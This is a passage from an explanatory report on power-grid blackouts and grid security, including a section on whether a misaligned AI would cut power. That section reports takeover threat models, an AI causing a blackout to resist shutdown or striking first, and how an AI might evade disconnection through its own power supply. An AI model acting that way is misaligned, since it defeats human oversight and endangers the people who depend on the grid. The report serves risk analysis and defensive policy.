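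Others then repeated the figure without mentioning the novel or Graham's caveat. Pry (2015), in *The EMP Threat*, told Congress that an EMP could kill "up to 9 of 10 Americans". James Woolsey, a former CIA director, gave a Senate committee two estimates of the share who would die, two-thirds and 90%. Power Magazine quotes him as saying that the Commission's 2008 report dealt with the matter briefly. Lowell Wood, a member of the Commission, gave its estimate as "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more" if the power stayed off for over a year, according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*. Estimates ranging from tens of millions to 270 million look more like guesses than model results.

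Wood and Graham both compared the country with its own past. Wood said that without electricity Americans would have only what they had in the 1880s. But the United States had 50 million people in 1880, and Graham's 30 million is closer to its population in 1860. The comparison is also loose, because farmers in 1880 had working horses and hand tools that few farms now keep, while modern crop varieties yield far more per acre.

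Measured death rates don't support the figure either. A year without power for 300 million people is about 110 billion person-days. One extra death per 100,000 person-days would mean 1.1 million deaths, so the 90% claim requires a death rate about 250 times higher than in New York, Spain or Puerto Rico. The rate could certainly be higher in a blackout that long, because ships and aircraft kept bringing food and fuel to Puerto Rico. Graham told the hearing that the Commission had estimated an average city has about three days' supply of food. Mass starvation would be a real danger if the whole country lost power for a year and no help came, but the evidence on HEMP does not establish that a blackout would be that large or that long, or that all relief would fail.

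### Responding with little electricity

A country could prepare for a pandemic during a long blackout by stockpiling equipment that works without mains electricity. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an epidemic starts to shrink once people prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Masks, open windows and keeping the sick apart all help prevent infections and need no power. Reusable respirators, which seal against the face and filter the air, can protect a nurse or a grid operator for months with an occasional change of filter. People can get instructions by battery radio when phones fail. None of this would replace intensive care, so more of the seriously ill would die.

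Generators and batteries can keep the most important services going. In Khartoum, UNICEF supplied a generator for a water treatment plant that serves over a million people, and distributed chlorine so that families could treat their own water. In February alone, WHO gave nine Ukrainian health facilities 18 charging stations and 12 energy storage systems (WHO, 2026). *This is what a war does* describes how Ukraine has also modernised its vaccine refrigerators and transport to cope with unpredictable outages. A hospital with solar panels, batteries and the right controls can disconnect from a dead grid and power itself. It still needs staff and medical supplies, and its panels produce much less in winter.

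These measures worked in places that could get equipment from outside. If a blackout covered a continent, food would become the harder problem. ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after global disasters, estimated that if the whole world lost electricity and industry, yields of the main crops would fall by between a third and a half once farmers had used up their stocks of fuel and fertiliser. People could offset part of this by eating grain that now goes to animals and biofuel. With little fuel, moving food to cities might be harder than growing it, and ALLFED's researchers have looked at older methods such as animal-drawn carts and wood-burning engines. Their scenario is far larger than a blackout in one region, where neighbouring areas would still have harvests, working lorries and electricity.

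## Would a misaligned AI have reason to cut the power?

A blackout would make it harder for people to organise against an AI system or shut it down. But AI also runs on electricity, in data centres that people build, supply and repair. A misaligned AI would have reason to cut the power only if it expected people to lose more from the blackout than it would.

### Arguments that it would

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes one of the best-known arguments about AI takeover in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He asks whether AI systems could defeat humanity and leaves aside why they might want to. In his scenario, they mostly behave well while they make money, recruit human allies and obtain servers that are safe from shutdown. They might then overpower people with robots or bioweapons, or get into computer systems worldwide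 until they can "disable or control most others' equipment". Attacking power grids would fit that description, but Karnofsky does not mention grids or electricity.

In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic warned publicly that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists ways this might happen, including a massive cyberattack that "cripples humanity's infrastructure". Infrastructure normally includes the grid, so the article implies a blackout but doesn't mention one. Smith and colleagues' RAND exercise mentions power supplies but doesn't explain why the AI agents would attack them.

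*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a prediction by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, that savvy AI agents will "enmesh themselves in essential functions like power grids" to make themselves harder to deactivate. This would give an AI a reason to keep the grid running. If a grid depended on the AI, the AI could threaten a blackout, but it would lose much of its protection against being deactivated if it caused one.

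None of these writers explains why an AI would choose a long blackout over other kinds of attack. The most plausible reason is self-defence. To shut down an AI that has spread to many computers, people have to find the copies, agree on what to do and get engineers to the right places, which is all harder without electricity and phones. This reason would be strongest if people were about to shut the AI down anyway, because it would then have little to lose.

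An AI could also cause a blackout without wanting one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system can do great harm without hostility, for example by pursuing a badly specified goal. But as with a malfunction, such an AI would probably not interfere with repairs.

### AI needs electricity too

Karnofsky's figures give a rough idea of how much electricity a takeover might need. He assumes that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run about 320 million copies for a year. If an AI chip does 10^15 calculations a second and uses about 1 kilowatt, including cooling, each copy needs a tenth of that:

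320 million copies × 100 watts = 32 GW

That is about as much demand as Spain and Portugal lost in their 2025 blackout. More efficient chips would reduce the figure, but an AI population of that size would still need a working bulk power system or something like it.

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself. People run the power stations that supply it, and they make and replace the parts that break. The AI's chips last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can do each step in the supply chain for new ones. Much of the knowledge is not written down, because engineers learn it from one another.

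A loss of electricity would affect an AI much sooner than a shortage of chips. If a sixth of the AI's chips wore out each year, it would still have most of its computing power after a year without replacements, whereas a data centre that loses grid power stops as soon as its backup power runs out.

AI Impacts also considers whether an AI could learn to do all this work itself. It would have to practise first or risk its future on untested skills, and people would notice an AI running its own grid or chip factory more easily than one lying about its goals. One reader objected that this overstates the difficulty by ignoring obvious partial solutions. The argument also depends on the AI having long-term goals. An AI that did not care about surviving might destroy itself along with its victims, as some murderers do.

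RAND researchers took a similar view of AI's dependence on people in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. They studied whether AI could wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate global heating. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* lists what they thought an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction
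- the ability to connect with key systems that control physical equipment
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American that an AI lacking any of these would fail. Some people would survive the first attack, and the AI would have to keep running without human maintainers while it found them in a collapsing society. In the pathogen scenario, the researchers expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

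Causing human extinction is far harder than causing a blackout, and an AI would not need to survive for years without people to benefit from a week-long blackout. But if it cut the power during a severe pandemic, it would lose its own electricity supply and face the problem of maintenance sooner. The RAND researchers thought an attacker might combine several methods, such as a pathogen and nuclear weapons. An AI that combined a pathogen with a long, widespread blackout would already need to have another way to keep itself running.

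### Could an AI keep its own power on?

A regional blackout need not affect the AI much, because copies of it can run in several countries and only those in the region would stop. The collapse in Spain and Portugal barely affected France. But people outside the region would also have power, and they could send help and look for the remaining copies. In a short blackout, the AI might get through a few hours on backup power, but people would have electricity again the next day and a strong reason to find out who had cut it. Gaining time is therefore a plausible motive for a local or brief blackout, but a weaker one for a blackout that lasts weeks across a large region.

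Data centres also have their own backup. Batteries usually carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and many operators store enough fuel for one to three days. After that they need deliveries. At 265 litres an hour per megawatt, as for a hospital's generators, a 100-megawatt data centre would need:

100 × 265 = 26,500 litres an hour

That is roughly one road tanker every hour. The largest AI data centres use several times more than 100 megawatts. Diesel would also be scarce in a long blackout, and hospitals would probably get it first.

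Data centres that generate all their own electricity would be harder to affect. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI began running gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, because it did not want to wait for a large enough grid connection. By early 2026, developers intended to build power plants for roughly 30% of planned US data-centre capacity, according to the research company Cleanview. Many of these sites may never open, and some would use their own plants only until the grid could supply them.

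With on-site generation, an AI depends less on the grid but still depends on people. Gas turbines need maintenance and a steady supply of gas. During the Texas freeze of 2021, power cuts shut down some gas facilities, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Solar panels with batteries need no fuel, but someone still has to repair them.

Even an AI that still had electricity would find it harder to act in a region that had lost it. The AI works through other people's computers, phones and networks, and many of these would stop within hours. It could not easily recruit helpers, earn money or order parts there. On present evidence, a weeks-long blackout across most of the places where an AI ran would probably harm the AI more than help it.

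### If AI stops needing people

This could change as robots and AI systems take over more work. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a simple model to show when an AI that doesn't care about people would still gain from cooperating with them. The AI and humanity divide a fixed stock of resources. If people receive a large enough share, x, to keep supporting the AI, it produces as much as it can with the rest. If they stop supporting it, the AI has all the resources but works at only a fraction, θ, of its full productivity. It gains from cooperation if:

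1 − x > θ

Suppose AI lets people produce five times as much from the same resources. In Mohseni's model, they would then need a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before AI existed. If that share is also enough to sustain their work, an AI gains by cooperating as long as the fraction of its productivity it would keep without them (θ) is below 0.8. An AI that would stop completely without human maintainers has a θ of 0, so it would lose a great deal by abandoning people. If it could run its own power stations, factories and repairs, θ would be close to 1 and it would lose little.

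Mohseni assumes that AI depends less on people as it becomes more capable, but notes that this might not happen if new tasks for people keep appearing. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) adds that this dependence protects people only if they give repairs and other support to AI systems that behave well and withhold them from those that don't.

An AI that no longer needed people would have one less reason to keep the power on, but that alone would not give it a reason to cut it. Mohseni cites a counterargument by the researcher Matthew Barnett, who thinks such an AI would also have less reason to harm people. His argument is most convincing if people can no longer threaten the AI and do not have resources it wants.

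An AI's motive to cut the power might be strongest while it could survive a blackout but people could still shut it down. Mohseni describes a related problem from the study of war, in which a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, so its rival may prefer to fight early. An AI that expected people to try to shut down AI systems for this reason might want to act first.

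A misaligned AI might also gain power without attacking anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states have to take some account of people's needs because they rely on people for labour, taxes and military service. If AI provided these instead, people could lose influence while the grid ran normally. An AI that expected this would have good reason to avoid causing a blackout, which would alarm people and might make them stop using AI.

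### Using a HEMP or an internet shutdown against an AI

People might also damage infrastructure to stop an AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines what the United States could do alone if a dangerous AI had spread around the world. He considers a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue AI or use up the computing power it needed. He calls the programs speculative and warns that people might lose control of them too.

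A HEMP would be a viable option, in his view, only if all of these assumptions held:

- The pulse would damage enough of the electronics that the AI used.
- The United States would have enough suitable weapons and missiles.
- The attack would harm the AI more than it harmed people's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would not mistake it for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

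Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold. A building with metal walls and no windows would weaken the pulse's electric field tenfold. The field also weakens with distance, so covering the mainland United States with a field close to its maximum strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. A HEMP might disrupt the grid more reliably than it would damage computers inside buildings, but people need the grid too. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people would have crippled the infrastructure they needed to fight it.

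An internet shutdown would avoid the nuclear danger, but the internet has few central points where anyone could turn it off. Vermeer considers three ways to try:

| Method | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Stop the largest network companies from directing traffic | Many of the companies are outside the United States, and an AI might find other routes |
| Shut down the system that translates website names into numerical addresses | Stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
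| Physically disconnect cables and exchange points | There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links |

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and coordinate that work without the internet. The shutdown could also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, and governments should plan together in advance and concentrate on preventing such an AI from emerging.

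He suggests that if authorities knew where the AI was running, they might do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. This would cause less damage and carry less risk of nuclear retaliation, but he does not analyse these local measures in detail.

### Electricity as a lever of AI governance

Some people who work on AI safety want governments to prepare for this before an emergency. Large data centres are hard to hide and often wait years for a grid connection. As a condition of connection, regulators could require owners to disclose who uses the computers and whether advanced AI models are trained on them. Independent auditors could check these claims, and owners would have to show that the site could reduce its power use or shut down when ordered.

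Governments already attach conditions to electricity supply for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI. Quebec's state power company has a separate tariff for cryptocurrency mining and can charge customers more if it finds that they misreported what they use electricity for. Ireland requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand. The European Union requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy use every year. These rules show that officials can ask what a site uses electricity for and set terms before it connects.

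The Irish rule also shows that protecting the grid can make AI harder to control. On-site generation can help a country avoid power shortages, but it would also let a data centre keep running after the grid operator disconnected it. To shut the site down reliably, a government would also need control over its generators and fuel.

Cutting the power would also be less useful against an AI that ran on many ordinary computers or in another country. Even if the site were known, the building might also serve hospitals, banks or emergency services. Sienicki and Sienicki list this kind of human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

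Suddenly disconnecting large data centres could endanger the grid. In July 2024 a fault on a transmission line in Virginia caused data centres using about 1,500 megawatts to switch to backup power almost at once. The voltage rose, and operators had to take equipment out of service to bring it down. In an emergency, operators might therefore have to disconnect large data centres in stages, which would give an AI more time to move elsewhere.

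## How do operators protect grids against each kind of attack?

Rules in North America, the EU and Britain make the most important grid companies defend themselves against hackers, but are much less strict for small ones. Few rules require protection against a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. Outside Ukraine, most substations have fences and cameras but nothing that could stop a drone.

Governments and companies designed nearly all of these measures with human attackers in mind. Most would work much the same way against a misaligned AI, since a firewall or a concrete wall blocks an attack whoever is behind it. The biggest difference is probably speed, because an AI might finish an intrusion before staff could respond.

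### Keeping intruders away from the controls

Companies start by separating their operational technology (OT) from the office network with firewalls that let only a few kinds of traffic through. Some also use one-way gateways, hardware that can send measurements out but physically cannot carry commands in. Firewalls did not reliably stop the AI models in Booz Allen's laboratory. A one-way gateway would be harder to get around, but it prevents engineers from adjusting equipment remotely, so many companies don't want one everywhere.

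Attackers can get in through the remote connections that staff and suppliers use. A company can make everyone who logs in remotely connect through one closely monitored computer and prove their identity in two ways, such as a password and a code from a phone. At the Polish wind and solar farms that hackers attacked in December 2025, the devices that handled remote access could be reached from the internet and let users log in with only a password.

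Monitoring inside the control network is meant to catch intruders who get past these barriers. Sensors copy the traffic between devices, and software looks for anything unusual. This is easier in OT than in an office network, because industrial devices tend to repeat the same few exchanges all day. Volt Typhoon was inside the network of a small municipal utility in Massachusetts that lacked such monitoring for more than 300 days. The FBI alerted the utility in November 2023.

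Protection relays limit the damage if everything else fails. A relay that takes its own measurements will disconnect a transformer during a short circuit even if an intruder controls the SCADA system. This works only if the intruder can't change the relay's settings, so some companies require a person at the substation to turn a switch before the relay will accept new ones. They may also install a backup relay from a different manufacturer. But a relay can't stop an intruder from switching off healthy equipment, because opening a circuit breaker is a normal command. Independent relays are therefore better at preventing blackouts that last months than ones that last hours.

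### What NERC CIP requires

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory security standards, known as NERC CIP (critical infrastructure protection), for the bulk power system, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them in the United States. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation, and in 2019 NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations.

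Companies must sort their control systems into three classes by how much their loss could harm the grid. Large control centres are high-impact. A power station is normally medium-impact only if it can produce at least 1,500 MW, and most other sites are low-impact. For high- and medium-impact systems, companies must control every outside connection, check the backgrounds of staff with access, log activity, assess their suppliers and prepare recovery plans. The rules for low-impact systems are much simpler.

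The standards don't cover many generators and utilities. They generally exclude power stations below about 75 MW and local distribution, which American states regulate. In 2015 hackers attacked Ukrainian distribution companies, and most of the equipment involved would not have been covered in the United States. Small utilities also have less money and fewer specialists. In 2021 Congress set aside $250 million to help rural and municipal utilities with cybersecurity.

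The classes make sense if attackers hit one site at a time, but they're less suitable for the coordinated attacks a capable AI might attempt. Ten power stations of 300 MW each produce as much as three large nuclear reactors, and all ten would usually be low-impact. In September 2025, FERC recognised this problem and proposed to approve stricter rules on remote access to low-impact systems and on detecting malicious traffic in them.

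### The new rule on monitoring

Until recently, the NERC CIP standards focused on the boundary of the control network and didn't require companies to monitor the traffic inside it. In January 2023, FERC ordered NERC to fill this gap. Inside Privacy's *FERC Orders Development of New Internal Network Security Monitoring Standards* notes that FERC limited the order to certain high- and medium-impact systems and asked for a feasibility study on the rest.

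The result was the standard CIP-015-1, which FERC approved in 2025 (FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025)). It applies to all high-impact systems, and to medium-impact ones that can communicate with outside networks, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Moves To Bolster Cybersecurity* (2025). In August 2026 FERC approved a broader version, CIP-015-2, which adds the systems that control access to the network and to the buildings, since an intruder could take over one of those to get in.

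Companies have several years to comply. Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* (2026) gives these dates:

| Deadline | What companies must monitor |
|---|---|
| October 2028 | Control networks at control centres |
| October 2029 | Access-control systems at control centres |
| October 2030 | Control networks at the remaining medium-impact sites |
| October 2031 | Access-control systems at those sites |

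The last deadline is nearly nine years after FERC's original order. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that continued, the tasks would be about 46 times as long by the first deadline in October 2028 as in August 2026 (2^(26/4.7)). Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but AI is clearly improving faster than regulators can change the standards.

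Companies can install monitoring earlier, but many haven't. Dragos found adequate monitoring in only 46% of the OT environments it assessed. The figure for grids could be higher or lower, because Dragos sells monitoring and assessed only its own clients, some of which aren't power companies.

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the warning in time. Against an AI as fast as the models in Booz Allen's test, that could mean within minutes. Software could block suspicious commands automatically, but operators are reluctant to allow this because blocking a genuine command could cause an outage.

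No American customer is known to have lost power because of a cyberattack. That may be because the standards work, but attackers may also have held back. There is better evidence for security software, which stopped hackers from destroying data at a large heat and power plant during the Polish attack.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, covers more of the local grid than NERC CIP. It applies to electricity companies, including distributors, with at least 50 staff or more than €10 million in turnover. They have to manage their cyber risks, warn the authorities within 24 hours of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The largest can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states had until October 2024 to put the directive into national law, but in May 2025 the European Commission was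 still pursuing 19 of them for failing to finish.

A separate EU code from 2024 covers companies whose failure could disrupt electricity flows between countries, and will take several years to come fully into effect. Since September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws that hackers are already exploiting, and from December 2027 it will generally require them to provide security updates for at least five years. Substation equipment often stays in use for 20 years or more, so it could still be running after its updates end.

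Britain's rules, the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018, apply only to the most critical operators. The threshold for electricity generators is 2 GW, far above the size of the small power station that closed for four days in July 2026. DESNZ's *Energy sector cyber security strategy* (2026), which Britain's energy department published in May with three partner bodies, accepts that the regulations don't cover the energy system as a whole. It sets these goals, among others:

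- By the end of 2026, hold an exercise in which government and industry respond to a sophisticated cyberattack on the energy system.
- By 2028, provide a shared capability for detecting intruders, after a pilot in 2027.
- By the end of 2030, introduce a basic level of cyber resilience across the whole gas and electricity system.

The department and the energy regulator, Ofgem, have already consulted on basic requirements for every company that holds an Ofgem licence, and on the highest standards for the most critical ones (Stephenson Harwood, *Cyber regulation in downstream gas and electricity*, 2026). The basic requirements would start from Cyber Essentials, a government scheme that covers measures such as firewalls and software updates. These would stop many simple attacks, but the scheme was written for ordinary IT and barely covers turbines or relays. Power stations below 50 MW also generally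 don't need a licence, so the requirements wouldn't apply to them.

These are plans, and part of them depends on a bill that was still before Parliament when Keir Starmer's government published the strategy. That government has since left office.

### Why operators patch slowly

A patch is a software update that removes a flaw. Office computers can install one overnight, but OT often can't. Engineers may have to shut down a generator or substation to install the patch, so they usually wait for a planned outage. They also need the manufacturer to confirm that the patch won't disrupt the equipment, since a faulty update to a relay could itself cause an outage. POWER reports that flaws take months or years to fix after they are discovered. Some devices are so old that nobody makes patches for them.

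The NERC CIP standards require companies to check at least every 35 days whether new security patches apply to their high- and medium-impact systems. Companies then have another 35 days either to install each applicable patch or to write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way, such as blocking the traffic an attacker would need to send. A company can therefore follow the rule while leaving a known flaw in place for a long time.

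Delays in patching have already caused trouble on the American grid. In March 2019 somebody exploited a known flaw in the firewalls of a renewable energy company that had not installed the available patch. Over about ten hours the firewalls repeatedly restarted and operators lost contact with their sites for up to five minutes at a time, but the sites kept generating power.

### The order on foreign equipment

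An attacker might not need to break in if a manufacturer had built a hidden way into the equipment. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters and batteries. On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over this risk and signed Executive Order 14421, which some law firms call 14420.

The White House order *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) covers power lines of 69,000 volts or more and many kinds of equipment, including transformers, relays, inverters, batteries and programmable logic controllers (PLCs). It excludes local distribution facilities. The Secretary of Energy can block a purchase or installation only if they find both that a "Covered Foreign Entity" had a part in the equipment or its software and that the transaction poses a serious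 risk. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) gives China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as examples of covered countries.

The secretary can also require companies to monitor, disconnect or replace equipment they already own, but must first consider whether this would endanger the electricity supply and whether secure replacements are available.

Little has changed on the grid so far. The Department of Energy asked for comments in September, with a deadline of 9 October, and has until 24 December 2026 to publish its rules, according to Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026). Trump signed a similar order in 2020, which led to one prohibition that December before the Biden administration suspended it in 2021 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

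Industry groups support the aim but not the method. They argue that restrictions should depend on what equipment does, not where it comes from (Trabish, 2026, *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*). They have a point, since a transformer with no electronics is much less of a cyber risk than an inverter that its manufacturer can switch off over the internet. But the order lets officials consider software and remote access, so the new rules could still make this distinction. Lithuania took a more targeted approach in 2024, when its parliament voted to stop Chinese manufacturers from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery sites but did not ban the equipment.

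The rules may affect batteries most. China supplied half of American lithium-ion battery imports by value in the year to June 2026, but only 3% of transformer imports and less than 1% of high-voltage circuit breaker imports, according to the research company Rystad Energy (UA.News' *Rystad* (2026)). It is unclear how the order treats batteries connected to distribution lines (Stoel Rives' *New National Emergency Reaches Grid Equipment You Are Buying* (2026)). The Federal Communications Commission's separate ban on foreign power inverters may close part of that gap (Jones Day's *Federal Actions Banning Foreign Grid Equipment Cause Uncertainty for Energy Infrastructure Projects* (2026)).

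The order would help only a little against a misaligned AI. It could remove some backdoors, but an AI could still use stolen passwords or ordinary software flaws, which American equipment also has.

### Hardening against an electromagnetic pulse

E1, the fast part of a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), threatens electronics, so protection starts with keeping the field away from them. A continuous metal shell around a control room reflects and absorbs the field. The US military standard for important fixed sites requires a reduction of about 80 decibels, or a factor of 10,000, which would cut a field of 50,000 volts per metre to 5. An ordinary metal building without windows might weaken the field only tenfold, to 5,000.

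Cables can carry the pulse through the shell, so engineers fit surge protectors and filters where the cables enter. A surge protector gives the sudden current an easier path to the ground. Engineers can also replace copper signal cables with optical fibre, which can't carry the pulse inside because glass doesn't conduct electricity.

The slow part, E3, requires a different kind of protection. It drives a geomagnetically induced current (GIC) through transformers and into the ground. A resistor in the transformer's ground connection reduces the current. In the earlier example, 800 volts drove 160 amperes through a loop with 5 ohms of resistance. Adding 5 ohms would halve it:

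current = 800 volts / (5 + 5) ohms = 80 amperes

A capacitor in the same place works better, because it blocks a steady current while letting the grid's alternating current through. But the blocked current may flow through neighbouring transformers instead, so companies have to plan these devices for the whole network.

Quebec provides some evidence that GIC blocking works. After a solar storm blacked out the province in 1989, its power company put capacitors on many long lines and changed its relay settings. Quebec did not black out during the severe storms of October 2003 and May 2024, although those storms may not have hit its grid as hard. No natural event resembles E1, so the evidence for shields and surge protectors comes from laboratories and simulators.

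American companies have no general duty to protect their grids against HEMP. A NERC standard requires owners of large transformers to assess the effects of a severe solar storm and correct any weaknesses they find. But the standard's reference field is much weaker than the E3 fields that EPRI and the EMP Commission assumed, and it does not cover E1. Trump's 2019 executive order on electromagnetic pulses required government agencies to study the danger but did not require companies to install anything.

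As a result, companies have installed little protection. Some have shielded new control centres or tried out GIC-blocking devices. EPRI ran substation trials, mostly unfinished in late 2020, partly to find out what protection costs and whether it causes new faults. A reliable estimate of the price of protecting the whole grid would also require knowing which sites need protection, and EPRI and the EMP Commission disagree about how much equipment would fail.

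Blocking GIC is probably the easiest measure to justify, because it also protects against solar storms, which will happen regardless of what an AI does. Shielding against E1 is harder to justify on the risk from AI alone, since an AI would have great difficulty causing a nuclear explosion.

### The physical security standard

After gunmen attacked the Metcalf substation in California in 2013, FERC ordered NERC to write a physical security standard, CIP-014, and approved it in November 2014. Companies must identify which of their large transmission substations could cause cascading failures or leave part of the grid unstable if attackers disabled them. An independent expert checks their findings. The company must then assess the threats to each site and write a security plan, which another outside expert reviews.

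The standard doesn't prescribe walls, cameras or guards. It also leaves out the great majority of substations, because losing them would not endanger the wider grid. NERC reviewed the standard after the Moore County attack and advised FERC in 2023 not to extend it to more substations. Concentrating on the substations most important to the wider grid is a reasonable way to prevent a regional collapse with a limited budget, but it does little for a town that depends on one unprotected site.

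Nobody can easily tell how well the standard works, because companies keep their plans secret and attacks on large substations are rare. Metcalf's owner promised to spend about $100 million on substation security, but in August 2014, while it was still improving the site, thieves got in and stole construction tools.

Fences and walls protect mainly against people on the ground. A drone can fly over them, and most substation equipment stands in the open air.

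### Ukraine's shelters

Ukraine has gone much further, with three layers of protection for its most important transformers:

| Layer | Construction | What it should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| First | Wire cages and large bags filled with stones or sand | Fragments from nearby explosions |
| Second | A concrete structure around and above the transformer | A direct hit from an attack drone |
| Third | A much larger and heavier concrete structure | Some missile strikes |

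The first layer is cheap and quick to build. It can't stop a direct hit, but it helps protect against fragments from near misses, which can pierce a transformer's tank or cooling system and may set the oil inside on fire. Ukrainian officials say that second-layer shelters have saved transformers from direct drone hits. This is plausible, since most attack drones carry far less explosive than a missile, but outsiders can't easily check it because Ukraine keeps details of the damage secret. Third-layer shelters take so much concrete, money and time that Ukraine has built far fewer than it first planned.

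Shelters also usually leave circuit breakers and the conductors that connect them exposed, so an attack can still cut the power, but crews can replace those parts much sooner than a transformer. Power stations are too large to enclose, which is one reason Russia has been able to damage them so badly. Air defence remains their main protection.

Building concrete roofs over thousands of transformers would be hard to justify in a country at peace. Barriers against bullets and fragments at the most important sites would cost much less and would help against the kinds of attack that have already happened in peacetime.

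### Who may stop a drone?

In the United States, a power company generally can't shoot down or jam a drone over its own substation. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a serious crime, and another law prohibits jamming radio signals. A company can watch for drones with cameras and radar, but listening to the signals between a drone and its pilot may violate wiretapping law.

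Until recently, only a few federal departments could legally disable a drone. In December 2025 Congress extended this power to state and local police who complete federal training, and it allowed them to protect critical infrastructure. Companies still have to call the police, who may arrive too late. Suppose sensors detect a small drone 2 kilometres away, flying at 20 metres per second:

time to respond = 2,000 metres / 20 metres per second = 100 seconds

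The new power would therefore help most at sites where trained officers are already waiting, for example after a specific threat.

EU law regulates how people fly drones, but each country decides who may stop them, usually the police or the armed forces. In November 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to let soldiers shoot down dangerous drones when the police need help. In Britain, a company that jammed a drone would normally break the law on radio interference.

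These limits are reasonable because a falling drone or a stray bullet can hurt someone, and jamming can disrupt other radio signals, including some that grid companies use. Jamming is also less effective against drones that steer themselves, which an AI could probably obtain. Nets or solid covers work however the drone navigates and don't require anyone to make a decision in 100 seconds.

### AI on the defenders' side

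In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, in which 12 large technology companies use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. POWER reports that the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that some firewalls use. It also found a way to combine several Linux flaws to take full control of a computer. Jim Zemlin of the Linux Foundation said such models were also producing workable patches, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer who had been sceptical, accepted that some of the patches were good.

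OpenAI said in September 2026 that it planned to use its Daybreak programme to widen access to GPT-6 Astra with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

AI can also help staff notice intruders. Amazon's cloud business says its AI system has reduced the time engineers need to analyse security logs from six hours to seven minutes. The security company Palo Alto Networks cites research finding that in 75% of breaches, the logs contained signs of the attack, but these were scattered across different tools and nobody acted on them in time. Both companies sell such products, and the figures aren't specific to power companies. But scattered logs are a familiar problem for utilities, which often monitor their office and control networks separately.

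Other systems model the grid itself. Duane Verner of Argonne National Laboratory said in November that a new AI model had performed grid calculations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, according to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026). Calculations that fast would let operators prepare for more than the N−1 rule requires. A grid with 10,000 important elements has 10,000 possible single losses but about 50 million possible pairs. If checking all the single losses took five minutes, checking all the pairs would take about 17 days at the same speed, or about six minutes at 4,000 times that speed. So far the laboratory has reported this speed only from demonstration projects. An attacker could use a similar model, but would first need accurate data about the grid, which operators already have.

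The Department of Energy also has a five-year programme, Project Armor, to assess important energy sites and improve their cyber and physical security. It began in 2026, so there are no results yet.

### Does finding flaws help if operators can't patch?

Faster discovery can make things worse for a while. If flaws appear and operators fix them at a steady rate:

known flaws still open = flaws announced per month × months to patch each one

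If manufacturers announce five relevant flaws a month and a utility takes 12 months to patch each one, it will have about 60 unpatched flaws at any time. If AI increased the announcements tenfold, that number would rise to 600 unless the utility cut its patching time to about five weeks. AI also lets attackers work out more quickly what a patch repairs and find equipment that doesn't have it yet.

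However, the flaws existed before anyone announced them, and attackers with AI models of similar ability may find them anyway. In that case, the utility is better off knowing, because it can block the dangerous traffic at a firewall or disconnect a device from outside networks without waiting for a patch. If attackers could not have found the flaws themselves, an announcement mostly helps them attack the utilities that are slowest to respond. Secrecy will probably protect utilities less as open-weight models catch up. Developers could still help by giving manufacturers and grid companies time to prepare before publishing details.

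Patches also don't fix some of the most common weaknesses, such as the default passwords that Booz Allen's models used. Manufacturers designed many older controllers to obey any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. To fix these weaknesses, operators have to change the passwords, restrict who can reach the controllers and eventually replace the controllers.

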